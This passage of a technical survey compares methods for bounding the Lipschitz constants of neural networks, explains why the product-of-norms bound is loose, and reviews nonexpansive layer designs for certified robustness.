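The bound is tighter than the product of the individual matrix norms when neighbouring matrices partly cancel if multiplied before taking the norm. The argument works in every p-norm because Q acts on each coordinate separately.

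The number of terms doubles with each layer, from 16 at five layers to 524,288 at twenty. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 40 neurons per layer, the method took 0.02 seconds at five layers and gave a bound of 9.0, compared with 24.3 for the product bound. At fifteen layers it took a minute and a half and gave 57, while LipSDP gave 3.9. At twenty layers it ran for almost an hour, past the ten-minute limit.

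### Bound propagation

Other methods bound the entries of the Jacobian directly over a region. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this in the ∞-norm for a box, where each input coordinate can move by at most ε.

A forward pass first bounds the input to every ReLU, which sorts the neurons into those that are always on, always off or undecided. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output towards the input. At an undecided neuron, it multiplies a Jacobian entry J by an unknown number between 0 and 1. Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. An older method, RecurJac, bounds the result only by the same range. Shi and colleagues instead bound it by two sloping lines, 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. This halves the gap and, more importantly, preserves the dependence on J, so that later terms can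 still cancel. They prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter.

If time allows, branch and bound tightens the result further. The algorithm picks a neuron whose state is not yet fixed, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, bounds each and keeps the larger bound. It then splits the remaining case with the largest bound in the same way.

The table gives average bounds over 100 test images. Branch and bound lowered the first entry in the last column from 688 to 397, but Shi and colleagues did not run it on the two larger networks.

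| Network | Product bound | RecurJac's relaxation | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 dense layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, 4 convolutional | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, 4 convolutional | 8.7 × 10⁷ | 714,000 | 25,100 |

The TinyImageNet bound took about 137 seconds per image to compute. It is 3,500 times lower than the product bound, but nobody knows how far it is from the true constant.

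### Exact computation

For very small networks, Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant exactly with LipMIP. They give each ReLU a binary variable, 0 for off and 1 for on, and write both the network and its backward pass as linear constraints on these variables. An off-the-shelf solver for mixed-integer programs then searches for the on/off pattern with the largest Jacobian norm. The method works for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

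That fallback may be useless in practice. When Shi and colleagues stopped LipMIP after two minutes on their dense MNIST network, its bound averaged 14,219, more than four times the product bound. Branch and bound can also reach the exact value if it resolves every undecided neuron, but it too scales poorly with network size.

Exact values are mainly useful for evaluating other methods. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell the digit 1 from 7, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average to compute the exact constant. The product bound was 213% too high, LipSDP was 114% too high, and a relaxation of LipMIP's integer program that allows fractional values was 39% too high. On networks trained on synthetic data, LipSDP was the closest of the three at 39% too high, compared with 362% for the relaxation and 997% for the product bound. Both tests put LipSDP at a disadvantage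 because the target was a local constant in another norm, while LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant over all inputs.

### Sampling Jacobians

The Jacobian norm at any point in a region is a lower bound on the region's Lipschitz constant, so the largest of many sampled norms is also a lower bound. Computing it takes little compute and works for any network that software can differentiate. In the tests by Jordan and Dimakis, the largest norm from a set of random samples was 42% below the exact value on the digit networks and 33% below on the synthetic data. Gradient-based optimization can find larger norms and so give a tighter bound. Luo and colleagues use it to check their constants for activation functions.

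A sampled value can be used to measure how much an upper bound could still improve, but it cannot certify stability, because the steepest point may lie between the samples. If the largest sampled norm is 5 and the best proven bound is 6, a better method can lower the bound by at most a sixth. If the bound is 6 million, we can't tell from the samples whether the bound is loose or the search missed a steep region.

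Software can return the wrong derivative at a kink, where the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. PyTorch, a standard software library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0, where the true derivative is 1. A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant computed from that derivative would be too high. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

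CLEVER, a statistical method that extrapolates from sampled gradients, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Its estimates were 37% too low on the digit networks and 28% too high on the synthetic ones.

### What each method can handle

The sizes below are the largest that these experiments handled within their time limits.

| Method | Size | Layers tested | Norm | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
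| LipSDP | 25 layers of 60 neurons (7 min) | Dense | Euclidean | All | Upper bound |
| ECLipsE | 70 layers of 120 neurons (13 min) | Dense | Euclidean | All | Upper bound |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | 70 layers of 120 neurons (3 s to 24 min) | Dense | Euclidean | A ball | Upper bound |
| Averaged operators | 15 layers of 60 neurons (3 min) | Dense | Any p-norm | All | Upper bound |
| Bound propagation | 6-layer image network (2 min) | Dense, convolutional | ∞-norm | A box | Upper bound |
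| Integer programming | About 70 hidden neurons (1 min) | Dense, ReLU | 1-norm, ∞-norm | A bounded region | Exact |
| Sampled Jacobians | Any | Any differentiable | Any | Sampled points | Lower bound |

Switching norms to suit a method can loosen a bound by more than the method tightens it. For a 784-pixel digit image, turning a Euclidean bound into an ∞-norm bound multiplies it by √784, or 28. Rewriting a convolution as a dense layer is no easier. The 64-channel convolution from earlier would have 65,536 outputs, and LipSDP would need a separate multiplier for each. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work, while the method of Pauli and colleagues covers more layer types but takes more computation.

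None of these experiments included attention or LayerNorm. The semidefinite methods require activations that act on one coordinate at a time with limited slope, and neither layer meets this requirement. For a transformer of realistic size, a designer therefore has to bound each layer separately and use sampled Jacobians to judge how loose the product of these bounds is.

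## Why the product bound is loose, and by how much

The product bound is exact only when every layer in turn stretches the same input change by the largest possible factor. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the bound is exact for almost any single layer made of a square weight matrix followed by an activation function, because some input puts every neuron at its steepest slope at once. When a second weight matrix follows, the bound can be too high by any factor.

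### Misaligned directions

The product bound multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, even when a later layer shrinks the direction that an earlier one stretched. In the earlier example of two layers that undo each other, replacing the factors 2 and 1/2 with 10 and 0.1 raises the bound from 4 to 100, while the true constant stays at 1.

SeqLip, which Virmaux and Scaman proposed in 2018, lowers the product bound more when the leading directions of neighbouring layers are less aligned, as Luo and colleagues explain. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of one layer's output for the input it stretches most, and let v be the unit vector that the next layer stretches most. With no activation function in between, their overlap is the dot product, the sum of the terms uᵢvᵢ. A ReLU can switch coordinates off, and in the worst case it removes every negative term. If u and v are random and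 the layer is very wide, the remaining terms add up to about 1/π, or 0.32. Fifty such layers have 49 junctions, so if only the leading directions mattered, the product bound would be too high by a factor of π⁴⁹, about 2 × 10²⁴. The other directions also carry part of the signal, so the real correction is smaller.

*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows how the true Lipschitz constant of a random network grows with depth. The networks have L hidden layers of N neurons, and their weights are normally distributed with standard deviation √(2/N), a common initialisation for ReLU networks. When N is large, each square weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.83, so the product bound nearly triples with every layer. But the matrix stretches a typical vector by only √2, and the ReLU then cancels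 that factor by setting about half the coordinates to zero, so a layer without biases leaves the squared length unchanged on average.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input. Dirksen and colleagues prove that this input is not far worse than the average one, provided that the network is wide enough and has no biases. The constant then grows with the number of hidden layers, L, only as √ln(eL), which rises from 1 to 2.2 as L goes from 1 to 50. Over the same range, the product bound grows by a factor of about 10²². With common random biases, their upper limit on the constant grows roughly as √L, still far more slowly than the product bound.

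The theorem does not cover networks of practical size. Its matching upper and lower bounds require N to exceed an unspecified constant times dL⁶ln(eL), where d is the number of inputs. For fifty layers, dL⁶ln(eL) is about 8 × 10¹⁰ times d. The theorem also applies only before training, which can increase or decrease the alignment between layers.

The addition rule for residual layers ignores alignment too, as the branches x and −x showed.

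### Inactive neurons

A ReLU blocks every change in its input while that input stays negative, yet the product bound always counts its slope as 1. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme example:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound from x to z is one million, but the true constant is 0. Since y is never negative, the second ReLU never switches on, and z is 0 for every x. LipSDP also gives a bound of one million, because its condition allows both ReLUs to have slope 1 at the same time.

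Many neurons are inactive for only some inputs. Two ReLUs in a row can produce an output that is flat everywhere except on one short interval, where its slope is −1,000,000. The network's constant then depends on whether any input makes the earlier layers output a value in that interval. The weight norms alone don't determine whether such an input exists, and in a deep network this is hard for any algorithm to decide.

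### Biases

A bias moves the point at which a neuron switches on. It can decide whether two neurons cancel each other, but it has no effect on the weight norms. Kuang and colleagues show this with a row of ReLUs that all receive the same input and have alternating signs. With ten neurons, the network is

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − … + ReLU(x + b₁₀).

Both weight matrices have norm √10, so the product bound is 10 for any biases. If all the biases are equal, each neuron cancels its neighbour and f is 0 everywhere. If they alternate between 1 and −1, only the five neurons with a minus sign are active between x = −1 and x = 1, so the slope there is −5.

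LipSDP gives 5 in both cases. It uses the weights and the limits on the slopes but not the biases, so its bound must hold for any biases. The bound is exact for the second network and too high by an infinite factor for the first. In a wide layer, the overestimate can be proportional to the number of neurons, and it can compound from layer to layer. Methods that analyze a limited region of inputs, such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local, use the biases and can detect some of this cancellation.

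### Rescaled neurons

ReLU satisfies ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive a. A designer can therefore divide the weights and bias entering a neuron by 1,000 and multiply the weights leaving it by 1,000 without changing what the network computes. The product bound can change a great deal. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

In a two-layer ReLU network whose first weight matrix is the identity and whose second is the row (1, 1), the product bound is √2, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but turns the matrices into diag(0.001, 1) and (1000, 1). Their norms are 1 and about 1,000, so the bound rises to about 1,000. Kuang and colleagues prove that a rescaling that preserves the function can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

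Computing the same function with a different arrangement of neurons can have a similar effect. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds ReLU networks that approximate x², for which the exact constant is known, from repeated copies of a simple piecewise linear function. One of the bounds it tests is exact when that function is written one way. When the function is written another way, that bound grows linearly and all the others grow exponentially.

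This cause is the easiest to remove because an optimizer can search for the scales that minimize the product. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to 97% test accuracy on MNIST.

| Method | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

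Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. For a network trained with an adaptive optimizer, the two methods gave nearly the same bound. All three figures are upper bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant, so comparing them does not determine its true value.

The search also works for activations such as tanh that do not scale like ReLU. In the Jacobian, the activation slopes form a diagonal matrix, and diagonal matrices commute. A diagonal scaling and its inverse can therefore go on either side of the slope matrix and be absorbed into the neighbouring weight matrices. This regroups the factors in the bound without changing the network.

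### Measured gaps

Even an exact global Lipschitz constant can exceed the network's steepness at every realistic input, because the steepest point may lie far from all of them. Xu and Sivaranjani varied the size of the input region for a 30-layer random network, and the product bound was 2 × 10¹³ times the exact Jacobian norm at the region's centre.

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the product bound with Jacobian norms in trained networks. In its smallest example, a ReLU classifier for three overlapping groups of points in a square, the largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 136. Sampling a million points across the whole square raised the maximum only to 144, while the product bound was 389, or 2.7 times as high. The output changed fastest near the boundaries between the classes. Training points lay close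 to those boundaries, which explains why the largest norm among them was close to the maximum found across the square.

The gap was larger for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. Its product bound was about 10²⁷ before training. After training, the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest Jacobian norm in a sample of 200,000 images.

Part of that gap could come from steep places that the sample missed. To check this on the smaller ResNet18, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms into a million new ones. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. On smaller datasets, images altered to fool the network and images unlike the training data raised the maximum norm only slightly. These tests make it unlikely that the constant near realistic images is close to the product bound. They do not rule out steep slopes at arbitrary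 pixel patterns, which a global guarantee must also cover.

Training did not always loosen the product bound relative to the largest sampled norm. In a dense network with layers of 256 neurons, the norm grew 63-fold and the bound 66-fold, so the ratio of bound to norm barely changed. With layers of 65,536 neurons, the norm grew 40-fold and the bound 10-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value.

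This comparison is impossible for a standard vision transformer because dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Even when a transformer has a finite bound, that bound can be enormous. Newhouse and colleagues needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ to match the accuracy of an ordinary language model.

### Tightening the bound by training

The networks with the largest gaps were trained with nothing to keep their weight norms small. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) puts the product bound into the training objective. Its classifier has an extra output, "cannot certify this input", which wins whenever the product bound is too large to rule out a different answer within a chosen distance of the input. The ordinary training loss penalises this output as a wrong answer, so training favours weights that predict correctly and keep the bound low.

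Leino and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the true constant by using gradient-based optimization to search for pairs of inputs whose outputs differ as much as possible relative to the distance between the inputs.

| Dataset | Training | Product bound | Largest stretch found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 99.0% |
| MNIST | With the bound | 2.3 | 1.9 | 97.0% |
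| CIFAR-10 | With the bound | 15.8 | 11.0 | 77.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 22 million | 360 | 35.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | With the bound | 12.5 | 5.9 | 35.5% |

On MNIST, the product bound fell from nearly 400 times the largest stretch found in the ordinary network to 1.2 times in the other. The true Lipschitz constant fell too, by at least 60-fold, because the ordinary network stretches the distance between some pair of inputs by a factor of 140, while the other can't stretch any distance by a factor of more than 2.3. Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network reached 85.7%.

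The remaining gap is larger on the harder datasets, but the bound may not account for all of it. Steep pairs are harder to find when the images have more pixels, so the search may have missed some. Leino and colleagues also used fewer power iteration steps when training on those datasets, and they suggest that more steps might give tighter bounds.

Kuang and colleagues offer an explanation for the tightening. The earlier example of two layers that cancel can be written as diag(t, 1/t) followed by diag(1/t, t). These layers return every input unchanged for any positive t, but for t of at least 1 their product bound is t², which is 100 at t = 10. Training that penalises the bound can lower t to 1 without changing the output along the way, and the bound then equals the true Lipschitz constant of 1.

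The result generalizes to any number of square matrices that multiply to the identity. Their product bound is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. The proof covers only networks without activation functions. For ordinary networks, the argument is that a model with many spare parameters probably has some way to lower the bound while leaving its function almost unchanged. Training is not guaranteed to find such a way, and the bound may still be loose if it does.

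### A layer designed for the product bound

Kuang and colleagues also replace the usual activation functions with pairs of sines and cosines. From a list of numbers v, their layer computes

A·cos(v) + B·sin(v),

where A and B are trained matrices. The layer's Lipschitz bound is the spectral norm of A and B placed side by side. This holds because the map from v to (cos v, sin v) has a constant of exactly 1. For each coordinate, the two slopes are −sin v and cos v, and their squares always add up to 1.

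This removes the problem of inactive neurons inside the activation, since the sine and cosine of the same number are never both flat. It also removes the need for separate biases. For example, the sum sin(x) + sin(x + π) is 0 for every x, but as an ordinary network with two neurons it has a product bound of 2. A trigonometric identity turns any such sum into a multiple of cos(x) plus a multiple of sin(x). Here both multiples are 0, so the cancellation that was hidden in the biases now appears in the weights, and the bound is 0.

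To deal with rescaling, each coordinate also has a trained scale λ. The layer uses λcos(v/λ) and λsin(v/λ), whose combined slope is still 1 for any positive λ, so training can adjust the scales without affecting the bound.

The training objective is the usual loss plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 updates, the method multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, which strengthens the penalty when the bound is above the target and weakens it when the bound is below.

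Kuang and colleagues tested the design on MNIST with ten target bounds between 10 and 100. They compared it with a penalised ReLU network and with layers that meet the target by construction. These layers include convex-potential layers and Sandwich layers, which build LipSDP's condition into the weights. The table gives the training loss for five of the targets, and lower is better.

| Target bound | Convex-potential | Sandwich | ReLU with penalty | Sine-cosine with penalty |
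|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Convex-potential layers had the lowest loss at the three tightest targets (16.7 and below), and the sine-cosine network had the lowest at the other seven. The plain ReLU network with a penalty beat the Sandwich layers at a target of 100, but at a target of 10 its loss was about eleven times that of the convex-potential layers. The penalty alone therefore worked well at loose targets, but the choice of layer mattered more as the target tightened.

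Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so the very low training losses did not make classification much more accurate. MNIST is an easy dataset, and the networks had only 100 neurons per hidden layer.

In a second test, Kuang and colleagues used autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, and required each one to be nonexpansive. The sine-cosine network's reconstruction error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks at best roughly matched principal component analysis. However, each network was nonexpansive in a norm learned during training. Nothing limited how unevenly that norm could weight different directions, so the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant could be well above 1.

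The autoencoders also show how tight the penalised bounds became. For the sine-cosine networks, the certified bounds were between 0.97 and 0.99, and the largest stretches found by a search were between 0.52 and 0.76, so the bounds were at worst about twice the stretch found. For the penalised ReLU networks, the bounds were similar but the search found only 0.25 to 0.51, making the bounds at worst about four times the stretch found. The search used three starting points per network and may have missed larger stretches, so the true constants may be closer to the bounds than these figures suggest.

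### Making decisions with a loose bound

A small product bound proves stability just as well as a small exact constant does. If a repeated block has a bound of 0.9, it converges, even if the bound is loose. A large bound doesn't show that a network is unstable, because rescaling the weights can give any ReLU network a bound of a billion without changing its outputs. A designer who rejects every network whose bound exceeds some threshold will therefore reject some stable ones.

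Even when the product bound is small enough to be useful, its looseness reduces the number of images that can be certified. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues used the product bound to certify correct answers for 58% of the test images. An exact bound would raise this to 64% if the true constant were as low as the largest stretch they found.

Ranking architectures of different depths by their product bounds is risky. In random ReLU networks like those of Dirksen and colleagues, going from 10 to 20 hidden layers multiplies the product bound by about 33,000, but the factor that describes the true growth, √ln(eL), rises by 10%. A designer who compared only the product bounds would conclude that the deeper network was far less stable at initialisation.

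The product bound can be more reliable for comparing networks within one family. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The bound overstated the Lipschitz constants, but it and the sampled Jacobian norms both rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, and then both fell. All the networks had the same depth and training procedure.

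When a bound exceeds the limit a design requires, rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network takes little computation and may bring the bound below the limit. A sampled Jacobian with a norm above the limit shows that the network violates it. If the limit lies between the largest sampled norm and the best available bound, the designer needs a tighter method or a direct test of the trained network.

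## Choosing convolutional and dense layers by their bounds

If every layer is nonexpansive by construction, the product bound is 1 at any depth, so a designer can add layers without weakening the guarantee. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs. Most are image classifiers meant to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

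Dividing each layer of a trained network by its norm would also reduce the bound to 1. But the divisors multiply across layers, and Prach and Lampert (2022) warn in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that this shrinks the range of the outputs too much. Most designs therefore apply the constraint during training. The optimizer adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into weights that satisfy the constraint.

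### The certified radius

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. Suppose that the map from inputs to scores has Lipschitz constant 1 in the Euclidean norm. The gap between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and zeros. That vector has length √2, so moving the input by a distance r changes the gap by at most √2·r. The prediction therefore cannot change while r is below

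(highest score − second-highest score) / √2.

This distance is the certified radius. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a radius of about 0.35, which is divided by L for a network with Lipschitz constant L. Computing the radius takes a single pass through the network. The radius guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. A common choice is ε = 36/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a 32 × 32 colour image, this allows a single colour value to change by 36 brightness levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values to change by 0.65 levels each.

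A large gap between a network's top two scores is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2 on one image, but changing the image by about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A nonexpansive network, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, had a gap of only about 0.34 on the same image, but this guaranteed that no change smaller than 0.24 could alter its prediction.

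The certificate also depends on correct software. Brau et al. report that Tobler et al. found exploitable flaws in the reference code for Leino et al.'s globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It preserves the length of every vector, because ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖², so all its singular values are 1. A chain of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and gradients keep their length as they pass back through it, but spectral normalization doesn't guarantee either property.

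An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality, so the optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ instead. Subtracting the transpose gives A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric. Two formulas turn A into an orthogonal matrix:

- the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

In both cases, transposing the result is the same as reversing the sign of A, which gives the inverse. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a. The exponential rotates by a, while the Cayley transform rotates by 2·arctan(a), which approaches a half turn but never reaches it. In general, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue.

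Convolutions take more computation than dense layers. A Cayley convolution applies the transform to the small matrix at each Fourier frequency, so it inverts many matrices per training step and needs circular padding. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) sums the exponential series by applying a convolution repeatedly, using five terms in training and twelve afterwards. It first scales the convolution to a norm of at most 1, so the omitted terms can change the output by at most 1% of the input's norm in training and a few billionths of it afterwards.

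Björck and Bowie's iteration (1971) repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. If all the singular values start at or below 1, none exceeds 1 later. Stopping early therefore leaves the layer slightly contracting but still nonexpansive, whereas stopping power iteration early can leave a layer that is not nonexpansive. BCOP, another orthogonal convolution, builds its kernel from small matrices that it orthogonalizes with Björck and Bowie's iteration.

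Brau and colleagues show that one Björck step is also a gradient descent step on a penalty proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I. Parseval networks (2017) add this penalty to the training loss. The classification loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality, so the penalty alone does not guarantee that they are orthogonal.

### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers (AOL), which Prach and Lampert introduced, avoid both iteration and inversion. They take an arbitrary matrix P and multiply its column i by

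dᵢ = 1/√(Σⱼ |(PᵀP)ᵢⱼ|).

To see why the result has norm at most 1, let v be a unit vector and write wᵢ = dᵢvᵢ. The squared output length is the sum of (PᵀP)ᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j. Since |wᵢwⱼ| is at most (wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2, this sum is at most the sum of wᵢ²/dᵢ², which equals ‖v‖² = 1.

For the earlier example matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), PᵀP has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). The rescaling divides the first column of P by √6 and the second by 2, giving singular values of 1 and 0.41. Spectral normalization gave 1 and 0.38, so the rescaling alone gains little here, and most of the benefit comes from training. If the columns of P are orthogonal, the rescaled matrix preserves all lengths, which allows larger score gaps and a lower loss, so training tends to move P toward such matrices. Prach and Lampert examined a trained convolution and found that its Jacobian was close to orthogonal.

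For a convolution, the scaling factors come from convolving the kernel with itself, so the computation they require does not depend on the image size. After training, the factors become part of the stored weights and add no further computation.

### SDP-based residual layers

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), combines a residual connection with this rescaling:

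G(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

Here σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, and T is a diagonal matrix with entries

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the q's are trained positive numbers. The AOL argument, with these weights added, shows that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Let two inputs differ by Δx, the inputs to σ by Δv and its outputs by Δz. Expanding the square then gives

‖G(x) − G(y)‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)/Tᵢᵢ.

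The slope condition that LipSDP uses makes each term of the sum nonnegative, so the layer is nonexpansive. Setting every Tᵢᵢ to ‖W‖² would give the convex-potential layer, which must estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration. SLL computes T directly, so it avoids the risk of underestimating ‖W‖.

The layer multiplies by W twice, so inference takes about twice the computation of an ordinary layer. Its input and output must also have the same width. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) pads the input with zeros to meet this requirement.

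### Sandwich layers

A Sandwich layer places the activation between two matrices:

G(x) = √2 Aᵀσ(√2 Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

The full version includes a trained diagonal scaling, but the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* shows that with ReLU the bias can absorb it. The slope condition gives ‖Δz‖² ≤ √2 Δz·BΔx. Replacing AAᵀ with I − BBᵀ then leads to

‖√2 AᵀΔz‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δx − √2 BᵀΔz‖²,

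which is at most ‖Δx‖². Multiplying the norms of the two matrices could give a bound as high as 2, so the joint constraint permits layers that separate norm limits would exclude.

*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) introduced the Sandwich layer and showed that stacks of these layers can represent every network that satisfies LipSDP's condition for a chosen bound. In its tests on CIFAR-100, a Sandwich model with 3 million parameters was about as accurate as an SLL model with 118 million.

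The extra computation is a Cayley transform in every layer and, for convolutions, two Fourier transforms and two inverse ones. Gradients can also vanish. In the network in the technical appendix, the gradient norm fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 3 × 10⁻⁷ at the first.

### ReLU and sorting activations

ReLU is nonexpansive, but it can shrink the distance between two inputs because it sets negative values to zero. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but a network that must stay nonexpansive cannot use them.

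The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two weight matrices that each have norm √2. Scaling both matrices down to norm 1 leaves |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

MaxMin avoids the loss. It takes coordinates in pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). For example, a layer of norm 1 can map x to (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final row (1/√2, −1/√2), also of norm 1, returns |x|.

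MaxMin only reorders its inputs, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix wherever the two values in each pair differ. It therefore preserves the length of gradients. GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved for the ∞-norm that suitably constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function, but the result does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm.

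ReLU is less limiting in residual layers. For example, the one-dimensional convex-potential layer uses it to compute −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that nonexpansive residual networks with ReLU can approximate every single-output nonexpansive function on a bounded region. It is unknown whether this extends to several outputs.

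### Comparing the layers

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven layer types in the same convolutional network, with MaxMin activations and the same loss. Each model trained for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. One of the layer types was LOT, an orthogonal convolution that computes an inverse matrix square root at every frequency.

The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent, for the best of up to four model sizes. The second column gives the number of passes through the CIFAR training data that a medium-sized model completes in two hours.

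| Layer | Passes in 2 hours | Work at inference | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 367 | One convolution | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 94 | One convolution | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 70 | Fourier transforms | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| LOT | 11 | Fourier transforms | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SOC | 201 | Repeated convolutions | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
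| Convex-potential | 522 | Two convolutions | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| SLL | 353 | Two convolutions | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |

SOC was best on both CIFAR datasets, but the convex-potential layer came close on CIFAR-10, trained faster and led on Imagenette, which has larger images. Prach and colleagues recommend the convex-potential layer overall. They suggest AOL or BCOP when inference speed is critical, because a network with either layer runs as fast as an ordinary one. Accuracy without certification followed a similar order, and these models ranged from about 74% to 77% on CIFAR-10.

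Memory limits rule out some choices. For a layer on 32 × 32 images with 3 × 3 kernels, the formulas for training memory imply that Cayley needs about 34 times as much as AOL to turn parameters into weights. LOT needs far more than Cayley, and its largest model did not fit in 80 gigabytes.

How easily a layer could pass its input through unchanged seemed to matter most. Convex-potential, SLL and SOC layers, which can all act like skip connections, generally did better. AOL and LOT, which start training close to the identity, came next, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. The technical appendix suggests that alternating MaxMin with layers far from the identity reduces the variation between examples and hence the gaps between scores. Slow training did not explain the ranking, since LOT did well despite completing few passes over the training data.

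### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. Its network has no convolutions and keeps its matrices orthogonal without recomputing them from free parameters. Each update multiplies an orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. The updates are small enough that two to four terms of the exponential's power series after the identity usually suffice. Truncating the series introduces slight errors, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch.

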